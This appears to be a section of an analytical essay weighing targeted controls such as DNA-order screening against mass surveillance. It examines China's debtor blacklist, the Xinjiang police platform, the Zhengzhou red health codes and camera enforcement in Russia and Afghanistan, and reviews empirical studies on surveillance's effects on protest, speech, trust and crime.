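UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. Even if all of them ordered DNA, screening orders would cover only about one person in 900. The synthesis company might learn what a biologist is working on, but not her politics or private conversations. Vetting is more intrusive for each person, though it applies to people who chose to work with dangerous pathogens.

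Screening only DNA customers makes alerts more reliable than screening everybody with equal accuracy only if plotters are more common among those customers than in the general population. They would be if attackers could not avoid ordering DNA. Suppose that the 8,000 plotters assumed earlier for the whole world all had to order DNA, and that 8.9 million researchers did so too. With the same error rates, nearly half of the people flagged would be plotters, compared with one in 1,011 when the system screens everybody. This is the most favourable case, because most real plotters would lack the skill to use what they ordered.

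Monitoring materials, laboratories and computing protects against fewer threats than monitoring people. DNA screening cannot stop somebody who attacks a power grid, and a government can exempt its own weapons laboratory from the monitoring rules. Chip verification is more useful against governments because its designers intend it for states that do not trust each other.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

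Bostrom's main objection is that controls on suppliers work only while the dangerous ingredients are scarce. They would be useless against the "easy nukes" he imagines, which people could make from things they already have at home.

No known weapon that could kill millions of people is as easy to make as the ones Bostrom imagines. Bostrom himself writes that humanity has not yet drawn a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and that no private group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. Making a pathogen still takes biological material, equipment and skill. Ordinary goods can kill on a smaller scale, as when a fertiliser bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, but Bostrom considers universal monitoring as a response to far greater devastation. Governments could address today's dangers more cheaply and less intrusively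 by monitoring materials, laboratories and computing, but they have barely tried to enforce such controls.

This reply may not hold for long. New techniques let researchers assemble genomes from shorter pieces of DNA, and Monrad and colleagues now think that screening gene-length orders is not enough on its own. They also warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods are improved. They remain optimistic, but accept that synthesis screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it a lower priority.

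Regular tests would give governments some warning that this control was failing. If the share of dangerous orders that get through kept rising despite repeated fixes, officials would have that evidence before they considered broader measures. The tests would not help with a sudden discovery that bypassed DNA suppliers, which is the case that worries Bostrom most.

### From watching supplies to watching researchers

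Closing the gaps in these systems would mean collecting more information about individual scientists. Each synthesis company sees only its own orders, so companies would have to pool their records to detect a suspicious pattern across them. Wittmann and colleagues think that judging short, heavily redesigned pieces of DNA would probably require evidence from a customer's other orders. Monrad and colleagues want to extend controls to contract research firms, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. They also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. Each step is a reasonable response to a real weakness, but together they could give the authorities a detailed history of what every biologist has worked on.

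Monitoring of AI could also expand from computing to people. Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well as large training runs. Officials can count chips, but to detect banned research they would have to learn what researchers write, discuss and test. Baker and colleagues warn that their verification methods would need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

In the United States, an effort to protect research has already turned into suspicion of researchers. The Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage, but went on to prosecute academics over undisclosed links to Chinese institutions. It charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in 2022 after critics said it had encouraged bias against people of Chinese descent. Scientists are particularly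 exposed to this kind of pressure because many cannot work without a grant, a visa or a security clearance, any of which a government can refuse without proving a crime.

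## How scores, blacklists and watchlists turn data into control

A government that can refuse a scientist a visa or a grant can put pressure on her without a trial. It needs only a record about her and an official who checks it before giving permission. Surveillance turns into control when an airline clerk, a guard or a bank looks somebody up and the result determines what that person may do. The record doesn't have to contain a score or come from AI.

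China has the best-known systems of this kind, and they differ greatly. A debtor on the courts' blacklist has lost a lawsuit and can normally get off the list by paying. In Xinjiang, police sent thousands of people to camps in a single week of 2017 because a secret platform had flagged them.

### The court blacklist

The Supreme People's Court's list of "dishonest" judgment debtors restricts individuals more often than any other part of the social credit system. The court started the list in 2013 and publishes the names and partly hidden identity numbers of people and company representatives who refuse to obey court rulings, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026).

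Courts put a debtor on the list only after a creditor has won a judgment and the debtor has both failed to comply and behaved dishonestly, according to China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018). Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, gives examples of such behavior, including hiding assets, threatening court staff and breaking earlier spending limits. The Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), says that courts do not list debtors who are genuinely unable to pay, and that they can give a grace period to those who are willing and may be able to pay.

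According to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026* (2026), the courts keep a separate "restricted consumption list" for debtors with too few assets to satisfy a judgment, who must avoid expensive travel, property, financial products and school fees.

People on the blacklist may not buy plane or high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. The 2025 edition of the Chambers guide also mentions bans on foreign travel, new loans and credit cards, and on private school for debtors' children. The courts justify the school ban on the narrow ground that anyone who can afford private school fees can afford to pay a creditor, but it resembles social scoring because it also penalizes children, who have not broken any ruling.

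The travel ban works because passengers need an identity document to buy a ticket, so the seller's computer can check its number against the blacklist. By July 2019 the system had blocked about 27.3 million plane ticket purchases and nearly 6 million train ticket purchases, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). Dai's *Life as one of China's 13 million 'deadbeats' means slow trains* describes a businessman who spent more than 30 hours on a slow train to Chongqing, a trip that takes three hours by air. Losing access to payment apps can be worse. Some debtors told reporters that they had trouble buying food because many shops refuse cash (VOA, 2023).

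A debtor can get off the list by obeying the judgment or settling with the creditor. Courts must remove a debtor's name within three days of compliance, according to rules reported by Xinhua (2016). The Supreme People's Court counts 17.1 million cases between October 2013 and June 2025 in which people complied or settled under pressure from the restrictions, according to *严格区分失信、失能被执行人 最高法发布典型案例*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. This suggests that the blacklist is effective at collecting debts, although some of these people would probably have paid anyway.

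Published totals are hard to compare. Xinhua's figure of more than 14.5 million people by July 2019 seems to include everyone ever listed, because VOA, citing the Financial Times, gives only 5.7 million for early 2020. That number had risen to 8.54 million by December 2023, about 1% of working-age adults. In 2024 courts added 2.457 million entries and cleared 2.821 million, so the list got shorter for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025). It shrank by another 5.2% in 2025, which would leave about 7.75 million people on it at the end of that year. This estimate is rough because the court counts entries, and one person may have several.

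Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the court, called the decline a "positive signal" that the measures were working. The decline may also reflect the courts' decision to stop listing people who cannot pay and to give others more time, so it is weak evidence that debtors have become more honest.

Determined people can get around the blacklist for years. Cao describes a debtor from Jiangsu province named Gu, who took 25 trips abroad despite the ban, including to the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. His own account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him, but such prosecutions are unusual. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu and Finder, 2026) gives a total of 4,461 convictions for defying court orders in 2025, or about one for every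 1,700 people on the list.

### Other blacklists, city points and the missing national score

Regulators keep blacklists for their own industries, mostly of companies. According to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, a firm classed as "seriously dishonest" can lose government funding, tax incentives and permission to issue securities. The lists are spreading into real estate, internet services, recruitment and energy. A fine ends when the company pays it, but a bad record can follow the company to other agencies. According to *Corporate reputation in China*, by the international law firm CMS, a company can apply for "credit repair" under rules in force since April 2026, and if it succeeds, database operators must stop using and sharing the negative record.

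The Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'* describes China's social credit system as mainly a centralised set of administrative data, which agencies can consult much as one computer program requests data from another. The system does not give every citizen a single score. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the citizen score "more bogeyman than reality". He quotes claims about it from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that a citizen whose score falls to 950 must undergo re-education.

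Even companies have no unified total score, though CMS expects the government to introduce one later. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for common rules on evaluating companies' credit. According to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026), one of the plan's aims is to help small firms get finance.

The belief that China has a national score is partly based on local schemes. In 2010 Suining county in Jiangsu gave each resident 1,000 points and graded them from A to D. Residents could lose points for drunk driving, but also for petitioning the authorities in ways the government disliked. Chinese newspapers compared the grades to the "good citizen" certificates issued by Japan's wartime occupiers. Sesame Credit, a private scheme from the company behind the payment app Alipay, added to the confusion. It let some customers skip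 deposits.

Later city schemes have been more formal. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, examines a city of one million people under the pseudonym "Meritown". The city's 2019 regulation set out how officials should score "society members", and researchers interviewed over 100 residents and officials about it. In July 2019 Lian Weiliang, deputy head of the national planning agency, said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. A city could therefore give a high scorer a free library card but could not lawfully ban a low scorer from the train.

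The Chinese government still wants to unify the separate parts of its social credit system. On 31 March 2025, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued a guideline with 23 measures for a credit system that covers "all types of entities" under unified rules, according to the government's summary. In an earlier action plan, *2024—2025 年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, the government had promised to speed up a national social credit law and regularly update the list of penalties that officials may use. NPC Observer's legislation-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed the law as not yet enacted in January 2026.

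*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, concluded that the system's main task had become enforcing existing laws. But a government can abuse a blacklist even if it doesn't score people. Daum, in *Untrustworthy*, rejects the popular picture of social credit but points out that China lacks independent courts that might check police power and a free press that might expose abuses. Brussee thinks people should worry more about other, more invasive surveillance, of which Xinjiang is the clearest example.

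### How a flag in Xinjiang led to a camp

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system that pools data on Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used with the platform and analyzed the app's code with help from the security firm Cure53. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) presents the results.

Almost all of the behaviour the app flagged was legal. It listed 36 types of people for officers to pay attention to, including those who had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" and those who had returned from abroad. It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and programs for getting around censorship. Other warning signs were rarely using the front door, avoiding the neighbours, and using an unusual amount of electricity.

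An alert about electricity use, for instance, appeared on an officer's phone as a task. The officer visited the household, asked for an explanation, checked the residents' phones if necessary and entered the answers in a form. The officer also had to record whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. A human was involved at every stage, but the officer had to explain away the alert and had little reason to risk clearing someone.

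In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the "China Cables", which include a manual for running the camps and several police bulletins about the platform. According to one bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention, so about two in three people flagged that week were detained. Another bulletin covered residents who had obtained foreign documents but kept their Chinese citizenship. If officials could not rule out terrorism, they were to put the person in a camp first and examine the case there.

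Southern Xinjiang has about ten million people, so the platform named roughly one in 400 of them in a week. Any search for terrorists on that scale must produce mostly false positives. Police in a country with independent courts would have to release nearly all these people for lack of evidence, but police in Xinjiang could detain them without a trial and never had to find out which flags were wrong. The false positives therefore had no practical consequences for the police, only for the people they detained.

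A second leak, which Human Rights Watch analysed in 2020, supports this account. It lists over 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in southern Xinjiang, including a woman the group calls Ms. T. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, on which researchers later reached her sister.

The camp manual also describes a points system similar to the score that foreigners imagine all Chinese citizens have. Staff gave inmates points for "ideological transformation", study and obedience, and the points influenced whether inmates could contact their families and when they could leave. The Chinese government called the China Cables fabricated and said the camps were vocational schools that prevented terrorism. The documents date from 2017, so they do not show how often a flag leads to detention now.

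A debtor can look up the blacklist, find the judgment behind it and pay, but someone the Xinjiang platform flagged for using too much electricity had no judgment to read or debt to settle. Both systems belong to the same state and use some of the same kinds of records.

### The red codes of Zhengzhou

During the Covid-19 pandemic, nearly everyone in China carried a health code on their phone. Visitors scanned a poster at the door to enter a station, shop or office. The app sent the visitor's identity and location to a government server, which returned a colour based on the risk of infection. A green code let the visitor in, while a red code barred them from trains and public buildings and usually meant quarantine.

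In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Many customers lived elsewhere in China and had opened their accounts online. In June some of them travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money back. They found that their health codes had turned red even though they had no known infection or exposure.

The city's disciplinary commission investigated after a public outcry and reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou and scanned a code there. The other 871, about two-thirds, had not made the trip but had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. The commission blamed two officials in the local pandemic headquarters, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, for ordering the change without authority. It punished them and three others who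 had carried out the order. Feng lost his posts.

This is a clear case of function creep. The officials needed only a list of depositors, which a disease-control system had no medical reason to hold, and the ability to change the colour of a code. They did not have to install a camera or persuade anyone to download an app. Guards at thousands of doors then enforced the decision without knowing the reason for it. They probably would have done the same for any other group, because a depositor's red code looked identical to an infected person's.

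The abuse was easy because the code was compulsory in practice, everybody had one, and a few people could change it centrally. A person with a red code also got no explanation and could not appeal before missing the train. Police number-plate networks in other countries lack this last feature, because an officer still has to stop the car and deal with the driver in person after an alert.

The case also shows that misuse on this scale is hard to hide. More than a thousand people knew they had no reason to have a red code, and they compared their experiences online. The National Health Commission then said that local governments must never change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. On 10 July, about a thousand depositors managed to protest outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities began repaying the smaller depositors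 within days. If the officials had turned only a few organisers' codes red, they might have attracted much less attention.

### Punishment by camera in Russia and Afghanistan

A state can also connect surveillance to punishment through ordinary criminal law. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* reports that Yuri, a pensioner from Astrakhan in Russia, wrote "No to War" on buildings in marker. The authorities identified him from camera footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom. In June 2026 a court ordered Sonya, a 15-year-old from the Stavropol region, to do 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny" on a bus stop. Russia's anti-extremism police were already monitoring the district, so her case may owe more to ordinary police work than to software.

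Moscow had more than 220,000 video devices connected to one data centre in 2023, according to the journalist Andrei Zakharov, whom Global Voices cites. The rest of the country is far behind. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras, or roughly a million, were connected to AI in May 2026. The outlet also reports that the FSB security service commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider") to find activists and forecast protests from news reports, but the contractor never completed it.

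Unlike a debtor, who can check a published list, someone with a marker pen in Astrakhan cannot tell whether a particular camera is among the 7%. Police can go back to old footage, so a person who gets home safely may still be caught later. Police arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a rally in 2021, and he was sentenced to four years in a penal colony.

A wrong match can hurt someone before a court is involved. According to a Human Rights Foundation newsletter, two Moscow policemen attacked a 15-year-old schoolboy from behind and left him with a concussion after a face-recognition system gave an 85–90% match with a suspect. The score describes how closely the faces resembled each other, but an officer could easily read it as an 85–90% chance that the boy was the suspect.

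The Taliban have installed over 90,000 Chinese-built cameras in Kabul and issued more than 100 decrees restricting women. HRF reports that officials can use the cameras to find and punish women who wear a headscarf improperly or go out without a male guardian. Tahmina, a former teacher, told reporters that officials were "waiting for you to break their laws". Officials say the cameras have face recognition, but HRF does not treat this as established.

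The Taliban would not need face recognition for much of their enforcement. A guard watching a screen can check a woman's headscarf and send a patrol. Face recognition would matter mainly for identifying her after she has gone home, or for counting how often she has gone out alone. Because the Taliban forbid things that are visible from across a road, even a fairly simple camera network gives them a great deal of control.

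### Whether social credit could prevent a catastrophe

Millions of debtors complied after the blacklist cut off their access to flights or credit, because they wanted to fly and borrow, and losing access was worse for them than paying. This gives supporters of a global surveillance system some reason to hope that scores and blacklists could keep dangerous people in check at less expense than constant monitoring. But a travel ban would not deter someone in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the group of people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

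Courts also list people only after they have been sued and have refused to obey the judgment. The list may therefore miss someone planning a first attack, who has good reason to pay their bills and stay off it.

A government might instead use low scores as a warning sign. Suppose, generously, that a blacklist covers 1% of adults but 10% of plotters. If one adult in a million is a plotter, then only one listed person in 100,000 is a plotter, and 90% of plotters are not listed. A group could evade the list even more easily, by sending a member who wasn't on it to buy the equipment. If five plotters each had an independent 10% chance of being listed, the chance that all five were listed would be one in 100,000.

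Records are more useful when they control access to something an attacker needs, because they then do not depend on fear. The flight ban stops a debtor from boarding even if he does not care about it, and a DNA company can refuse a customer who is not afraid of prison. Records used this way work more like a licence than a punishment, as in the vetting of staff at pathogen laboratories.

Gu's 25 foreign trips show how such a gate fails. He got tickets and used his relatives' bank cards, and neither is hard in a country where millions of people buy tickets every day. A gate on dangerous materials would have a better chance of working because there are fewer sellers, each sale is larger and slower, and the seller can ask what the goods are for. It would still need a way to stop customers from passing the materials on.

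The record must also be relevant to the danger. Previous thefts from a laboratory, violent threats or false statements on an order form are better evidence that a microbiologist might misuse a virus than unpaid debts, which are very weak evidence. China's industry blacklists come closer to recording relevant behavior than its court list does. Since 2023, for example, the Ministry of Emergency Management has had rules for listing companies and responsible individuals after serious breaches of workplace safety, including those involving hazardous chemicals. These rules mostly apply after a violation, so they may keep a careless manager from causing another accident, but they are much less likely to catch someone who is carefully planning a first attack.

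A broad record might catch scattered warning signs, like those before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, that a narrow one would miss. That is an argument for monitoring what everyone writes and does, but scores and travel bans add nothing to such monitoring. Once investigators have good evidence that someone is planning mass murder, they should arrest him, since lowering his credit score would only warn him.

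If a government removes the irrelevant records and checks only people who want dangerous materials, it has a licensing system with published grounds for refusal and, ideally, a right of appeal. The system needs no file on the rest of the population. Officials could still abuse it, for instance by refusing materials to a biologist who had criticised them, but a register of people who buy pathogens would not let them strand bank customers. The Zhengzhou officials could do that because a disease-control system already governed everyone's access to trains and buildings.

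## Measured effects on protest, speech and trust

Nobody knows how many more bank depositors would have protested in Zhengzhou in July 2022 if officials had not interfered with their health codes. Case studies like those of Privacy International and Sania and colleagues can document how a government used a tool, but they can't measure its effect, because that requires estimating what people would have done without it.

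Comparing places with many cameras to places with few gives a misleading picture of how cameras affect protest, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras may have more protests than its neighbours even if the cameras prevent some.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied 344 Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. They used a global database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched these with local police contracts for face-recognition software.

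The study first found that police buy more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations (about 0.7 of a contract) in the next quarter.

To find out whether the software then reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which the police cannot choose. When unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain, thunder and visibility helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. The model was

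unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(A × W) + other factors

where W is how favourable the weather was to unrest and A is how much face recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. If the software suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative, because the same weather should then produce less unrest where the police have more of it.

β₂ was about 0.92 and β₃ about −0.23, with everything measured in standard deviations. Where police had an average amount of face recognition, a one-unit improvement in the weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92. Where they had one standard deviation more, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was larger, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

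The size of the effect is very uncertain. With all the study's controls included, its standard errors imply a reduction of between about 2% and 54%. Although the weather may be random, police don't buy equipment at random, so well-equipped prefectures might differ in some other way that reduces unrest. The researchers checked this using face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, and found no significant effect, but that estimate was also negative. If the two estimates were independent, the difference between them would fall just short of conventional statistical significance.

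Because the unrest figures come from news reports, a government that bought software and also suppressed the news would appear to have less unrest than it really had. The researchers found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats. Censors would probably not treat these alike, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result.

A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the idea that the need for labour used to limit surveillance and that AI reduces that need. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

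### More arrests and less public spending

A government that faces fewer protests may still be repressing more people. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who does not know who the regime's opponents are has to keep the whole population content, for instance by paying for public services. Once digital surveillance identifies the most radical opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

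Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems, using counties without a new system to estimate what would have happened anyway. After installation, public security spending and arrests of political activists rose, while the provision of public goods fell. This supports the theory, but only if both groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. They might not have if the government equipped the most restless counties first. Part of the increase in security spending may be the cost of the equipment.

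The fall in unrest is compatible with the rise in arrests, because police who can identify organisers may arrest a few of them and prevent a protest that hundreds would have joined.

### Whether buyers abroad become more repressive

Chinese police contracts also help firms sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a firm became three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. They identified 176 export deals across 7,837 face-recognition firms. But many kinds of government buy surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies.

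Many governments that bought surveillance technology were already repressive, so repression after a purchase is not evidence that the technology caused it. Iran was imprisoning dissidents long before it acquired Chinese and Russian face-recognition technology. Global Voices counts eleven "smart city" projects with Chinese participation in the United Arab Emirates and seven in Saudi Arabia. It cites an index that classes 16 of the region's 20 territories as authoritarian, so even a company that chose its customers there at random would mostly supply authoritarian governments.

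*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the four researchers who wrote *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in imports of American AI. Purchases of the Chinese technology coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyer's political institutions, but this is only a correlation. A government facing unrest might buy cameras and jail its opponents in the same year, and it might have jailed them even without the cameras.

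In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They found that digital repression increased after the projects in autocracies, but found no effect in democracies. This suggests that what a government does with the equipment depends on the country's courts, laws and civil society. However, governments chose when to sign the contracts, so the projects may not have caused the increase. Most of the projects also predate today's AI.

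### What informers did to trust

The best evidence on trust comes from the Stasi's informers in East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) uses large regional differences in the number of informers, which arose partly because some Stasi district offices recruited more heavily than others. The researchers could therefore compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which should have been similar in most other ways.

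After reunification, people in the parts of East Germany where the Stasi had spied more heavily had less trust in each other and in institutions. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less often self-employed. These differences persisted long after the Stasi had gone. The comparison could mislead if district officials who recruited more informers also governed differently, or if the people who most resented the spying moved away.

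Cameras may discourage protest without causing as much distrust between people as informers did. Informers were often colleagues and friends, so fear of the state gave people a reason to distrust those around them. Xu (2022) compared digital with in-person surveillance in an experiment in China, and used a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin to check whether the results held outside the experiment. He found that both kinds deter people from taking part in politics. But he considers digital surveillance less intrusive, and concludes that it could expand quickly without much resistance.

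### Reading and speaking after Snowden

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined whether Snowden's disclosures, which began in June 2013, deterred people from lawful reading. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a government list of terrorism keywords, including articles on dirty bombs and suicide attacks, and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after June 2013 than before.

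An average can also fall because of an earlier trend, so Penney fitted a model that separates a sudden change from a gradual one:

views = β₀ + β₁(month) + β₂(after June 2013) + β₃(months since June 2013)

Here β₂ is the immediate change in views, and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend. Penney estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of May's total, with no significant change in the trend. But two conflicts in Gaza had greatly increased traffic to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the estimated drop was 693,617 views, just under a quarter, and the trend changed from a monthly gain of 41,421 views to a monthly loss of 26,092. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on excluding the Hamas article, although the conflicts were a good reason to exclude it.

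The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the US Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond to the analysis. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April might have caused the peak, in which case part of the later fall was a return to normal. Penney's model allows only one break, in June, so it could attribute an earlier decline to the disclosures.

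Salzberg also found that the 48 articles had very different trends, and he argues that adding them together makes the result look more certain than it is. Penney replied that separating them adds noise. By Salzberg's own calculation, the model gives the same average drop either way, so his objection makes the estimated drop less certain but no smaller. Penney had also compared the articles with groups of less sensitive ones, but Salzberg considers these poor controls because their trends already differed from those of the 48 articles before June 2013. Salzberg found no long-term decline in data that ran to 2018.

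Salzberg was working for the side with an interest in finding no effect, and he offered no alternative model. But his point about timing is strong, because the disclosures cannot have caused a fall that began before them. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), published in *The Signpost*, a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, notes that Penney counted only desktop views at a time when readers were switching to phones. The switch could explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one. The same review reports that an earlier study of Google searches found a much smaller fall of 5% for sensitive terms.

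Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from one to five, slightly below the midpoint. That suggests mild caution overall, though a minority could still be very afraid.

Speaking can be riskier than reading because other people see it. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff asked 255 Americans whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American airstrikes, after reminding some of them, chosen at random, of government monitoring. The reminder made some people, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them. Penney could not randomise exposure to the Snowden news in this way, but Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do in an invented situation.

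Any effect of surveillance on behaviour may fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people regulate their own behaviour and watch each other, but that they get used to it and reconsider how risky it is to disobey. Studies done soon after a government installs cameras could therefore overstate the cameras' long-run effect.

### Whether Chinese citizens support surveillance

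Surveys suggest that surveillance is popular in China. For *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people online and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. In *Between security and convenience* (2021), Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel found that 67% of Chinese respondents accepted face recognition, compared with 38% of Germans.

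Supporters of surveillance can reasonably cite these figures, since many people value safety and convenience. But someone who fears surveillance also has a reason to praise it in a survey, so a high approval rate could partly result from a chilling effect.

Researchers can reduce the problem of people hiding their views in surveys by using a list experiment. They give one group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which people did. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments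 put support at only 50–70%. The results also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

These results show that many people hide their opinions, but not how much this inflates the approval figures for cameras or social credit. People may also approve of a system because they know little about it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Kostka and two co-authors found that students supported social credit less when they learned that the state could use it for repression.

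Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, used a similar approach in two online experiments with over 1,000 people each. All participants read about the benefits of digital surveillance, and three of the four groups also read about the state's intention to use it to control people. They then judged four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public areas. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh the risks and benefits of each measure, so they may accept one and reject another. But rejecting a measure in an online survey is much easier than resisting it in public, and some participants may have been afraid to reject one even in the survey.

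### Effects on crime

The evidence that cameras reduce crime is fairly good, at least for ordinary crimes. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Most of these cameras did not use AI.

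In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities and found that homicide and other serious violence fell in those whose police adopted face recognition, relative to the others. Police departments that buy new software may change their methods or leadership at the same time, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

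These benefits matter to people who would otherwise be victims, but a camera that deters a car thief might not deter anyone in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

### Which effects are causal

The evidence of a causal effect is strongest for Stasi informers damaging trust. The evidence that face recognition suppresses unrest in China is moderately strong, though the size of that effect is poorly known. In both East Germany and China, a one-party state could punish the people it identified, so the studies measure the effect of surveillance combined with that power. The same cameras might deter fewer people where courts protect peaceful protesters.

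Xu's finding that surveillance increases arrests and reduces public goods is plausible, but it depends more heavily on the assumption that the counties would have changed in the same way without surveillance. The drop in Wikipedia reading fits a short-lived chilling effect, but the decline in May makes the cause uncertain. Evidence that surveillance imports make governments more repressive is still mostly correlational. A stronger test would compare governments that received the equipment with similar ones that ordered it but never got it, for instance because sanctions stopped the supplier.

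## Whether AI surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent

If surveillance helps a government repress its opponents, it may also help that government stay in power longer. The extreme case is stable totalitarianism, in which a regime has total control over its subjects and could last indefinitely. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. The largest of them collapsed or softened within a few decades, but AI might remove the weaknesses that caused this.

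### Why the largest totalitarian states did not last

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to fail or just unlucky. He has few cases to go on, since he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as one. But he thinks most of the evidence suggests that totalitarian rule could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and remained very secure even while starving millions of people.

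In Caplan's account, the weak point of totalitarian regimes was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union broke up. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can shield its future leaders from such comparisons by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from the rest of the world, and its rivals may get so far ahead that they can remove it at little risk. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be much more stable in a world without free countries, under either one global government or a few totalitarian ones.

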